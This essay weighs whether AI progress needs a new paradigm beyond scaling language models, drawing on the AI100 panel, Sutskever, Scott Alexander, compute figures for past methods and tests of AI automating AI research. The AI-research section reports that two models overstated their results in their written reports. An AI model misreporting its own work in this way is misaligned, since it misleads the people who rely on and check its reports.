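Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The 2026 panel, whose 12 members were chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, takes a less radical view. One of its main conclusions is that scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel says this is moving the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute.

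Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that developers are using up the supply of good new data and that training the largest models has become too expensive. The panel thinks progress will now come from better algorithms, smaller models, and longer reasoning.

These reasons concern supply and cost, so they do not support the claim that language models are the wrong foundation. Epoch AI's estimates show that the shortage of good text is real. The point about cost is harder to assess, since the largest companies are still increasing their spending quickly. It makes more sense alongside the panel's remark that AI "is not yet paying its way", because investors may not fund that spending indefinitely. The panel does not expect progress to stop, and it concludes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

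Ilya Sutskever goes further than the panel, because he thinks something basic is missing. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he divided the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Scaling appealed to companies as a low-risk investment, because they knew that more data and compute in a larger network would give a better model, whereas a research project might give nothing. He thought the data for scaling was running out, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

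Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He expected a second student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does well, to have the better career. This is close to Marcus's objection, though Sutskever wants to improve how neural networks learn rather than add explicit rules.

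Sutskever expected it to take five to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person. He said the field had more companies than ideas, and that testing an idea does not take the largest computers. Like his talk on peak data, this view suited his own company, which had raised only $3 billion. He had said that scaling would not be enough, but not that it would stop working. Scaling seemed to continue over the following year, as OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again within three months.

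### Alexander's case for a short wait

Some critics say human-level AI needs something other than a language model. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common conclusion that such AI must therefore be far off. He lists the landmark discoveries behind current models, including the multi-layer neural network in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017, and asks how far back along this path we would have to go. Among these critics, LeCun would keep deep learning but replace the language model, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

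Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait for the next major advance. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for something equally important is another nine years, and for something as important as deep learning it is 16. By the same law, there is a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within about three years, and of one like deep learning within about five. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to be enough for human-level AI think it will arrive about that soon.

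Readers objected that the estimate depends almost entirely on when it is made. In 2018, a year after the transformer, the same rule would have predicted a successor in a year. In 2007, it would have predicted a 40-year wait for deep learning, which arrived three years later. Another reader thought the time before a discovery was a better guide to its difficulty than the time after it. Deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer network, so another advance of that size might take 40 or 50 years. Alexander replied that recent gaps deserve more weight because conditions may have changed.

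One compromise is to average the two gaps, 43 years and seven years, and assume that such discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate. The average wait is then 25 years, which gives a 25% chance of a discovery within about seven years and a 50% chance within 17. That is slower than Alexander suggests, but the prospect is not remote. There are also far more AI researchers now than in 1967, which should shorten the wait unless new ideas have become harder to find just as quickly.

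Alexander also claims that a new method will appear roughly when the field needs one. While scaling works, leading companies have little reason to risk anything else. If it stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try proposals they already have, and then more scaling with a new method. OpenAI's recent history partly supports him. Most people first heard of a problem in November 2024, when journalists reported that the company's next large pretrained model was a disappointment, but OpenAI had already released a replacement, o1, two months earlier, after at least a year of work on reasoning.

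One reader objected that smaller laboratories, which can't afford to scale, already have strong reason to try unusual ideas, yet none has overtaken the leaders. Their ideas may be poor, or they may work well only at a scale that small laboratories can't reach, just as the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with compute. The second explanation would support Alexander's view, because a large company could then succeed where smaller ones had failed.

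Another reader expected stalled scaling to cause an economic crash that would cut investment in AI by orders of magnitude. The reply was that demand for existing models would keep data centres busy for a while, and that investors had waited out an apparent slowdown in 2024. That seems right for a stall of months. Investment would be much harder to sustain through a stall of several years, and the search for new methods would have to continue with less money.

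A comment on LessWrong's copy of Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* raises a more basic doubt about timing. The success of language models is the main reason many people expect human-level AI soon. The comment argues that if these models turn out to be inadequate, there is no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and has not produced one. This is a good answer to anyone confident of a quick replacement, but Alexander's argument needs only a reasonable chance of one, which the comment doesn't rule out.

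### How earlier methods arrived

Past methods took little compute to demonstrate, and the ideas behind them were often years old before anyone used them widely. The table lists an early demonstration of each of three methods, the product that made it prominent, and the compute used in an early success.

| Method | Early demonstration | Prominent product | Gap | Compute in an early success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
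| Transformer | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5.4 years | 2 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Instruction tuning | September 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 1.2 years | 5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| RL for reasoning | March 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 2.5 years | 10^23 FLOP |

The Google team behind the transformer trained its larger model on eight graphics chips in three and a half days. Training Grok 4 took about 20 million times as much compute. In 2012, Sutskever and two colleagues used even less compute than the Google team to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning. They trained it on two gaming cards in less than a week.

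OpenAI trained InstructGPT with instruction tuning and RL from human feedback. That training took 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The feedback method dated from 2017, when researchers used it to train AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games.

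Reasoning models also grew out of published ideas. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning and is then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute o1 needed, so the table gives a rough figure for the RL used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Within days, a team at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect by training a small model on a simple number puzzle for about $30.

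These figures understate the resources needed to discover a method because they leave out failed experiments. Repeating a known method also takes far fewer resources than finding it. And each method had to show some benefit at the scale its inventors could run, so we can learn little from the record about ideas that work only in much larger runs, which nobody would have found in 2017.

About four years passed between the transformer and instruction tuning, and three more before o1. If that spacing held, another method of similar importance would appear in 2027 or 2028, but three cases are too few to establish a schedule. They are better evidence that the next important method may already be described in a paper, though few people have tried to scale it up. Such a method might not satisfy the critics, since instruction tuning and reasoning RL both improved language models without replacing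 them.

### What existing data centres change

Much of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up. GPT-3, which appeared three years after the transformer paper, used about 14,000 times as much compute as the paper's larger model. Developers had to raise the money, buy the chips and write the software to link them. Alexander argues that scaling up a new method would now take much less time because the data centres already exist.

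An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. By a rough calculation, a site with 1.1 million of these chips, the planned capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, could do the arithmetic for GPT-3 in about 12 minutes and for a 10^26 FLOP run in under three days. Real runs take longer because they have to process batches in order. But one site could still take a promising method from a small demonstration to GPT-3's scale in a day, if its owner set aside the site's other work.

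Several things could slow this down. Current chips are designed for the large matrix multiplications that transformers need, and a more brain-like method with irregular connections might run inefficiently on them. A method that learns from experience, as Sutton wants, might be limited more by time than by computation. Many copies can gather experience in parallel, but finding out whether an early decision in a year-long project was right still takes a year. New methods also tend to fail in unexpected ways as they are scaled up, and engineers need time to understand each failure.

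A stall in new construction would at first leave a large reserve of compute for a new method to use, but the reserve would be much smaller after a long wait. AI chips become outdated within several years, so a method that arrived ten years after investment stopped would have to run mostly on old machines.

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to go from seeming barely relevant to surpassing people with very little further research, and he thinks that speed is dangerous. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Foom & Doom 1* expects a smoother change, because developers could combine the new method with language models and train it on 10^26 FLOP of human examples. Reasoning RL arrived this way. A method that could not use pretrained models would start further behind, but it could also arrive more abruptly.

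### Whether AI could find the method

Many people in the field expect AI to do much of the search for new methods. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a common view that AI systems will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and that the resulting feedback will greatly speed up progress. On this view, language models only have to be good enough to invent what comes next, even if they never become human-level AI themselves.

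In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and allowed them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their written reports. A company that used such agents to search for a method would therefore have to check their claims carefully, which would take up some of the human time it had hoped to save.

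Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it. Any test of rediscovery has this problem, because each new model is trained on data that includes the answer. The test also covered only one method, and a model that failed to find it might have found another.

The results also fit those in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering themselves, building and running the experiments, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

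Results are harder to check in AI research than in mathematics, which may explain why AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis but not match a recent training method. A mathematician who uses Lean knows immediately whether a proof is correct. An AI experiment can take days of computing, and its result is noisy and may change at a larger scale. Much of the skill is in choosing which experiment to run, and RL has the fewest clear rewards for that kind of judgement.

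The current evidence suggests that AI will be more useful for testing ideas than for coming up with them. That could matter a great deal if the next method is already in the literature, because agents could build and try hundreds of proposals that nobody has had time for. The evidence gives less reason for optimism if the field needs an entirely new concept.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but argues against the stronger claim that this will lead to runaway progress. He calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, each 1% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of r%, which leads to another, and so on. If r is 1 or more, the gains never die out. If r is less than 1, they add up to 1/(1 − r) times the original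 improvement. Naam's figures would imply that r is between 0.1 and 0.2, in which case feedback adds only 11% to 25%.

Naam's reasons are that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas get harder to find, and that even keeping the present pace takes exponentially more resources. In a November follow-up, Naam added that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied.

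Naam's estimate is lower than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose most generous figures put the loop at more than half the strength it needs. Their model gives a shortfall of five to ten times only if AI makes researchers about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a factor of four. The disagreement depends heavily on this number, which nobody has measured well. Naam also wrote before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which weakens his claim that there was no sign of acceleration.

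Naam still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. His argument is also about a loop that has to sustain itself, whereas replacing a stalled method might take only one good discovery. A loop too weak to sustain itself could still help researchers make that discovery a few years sooner.
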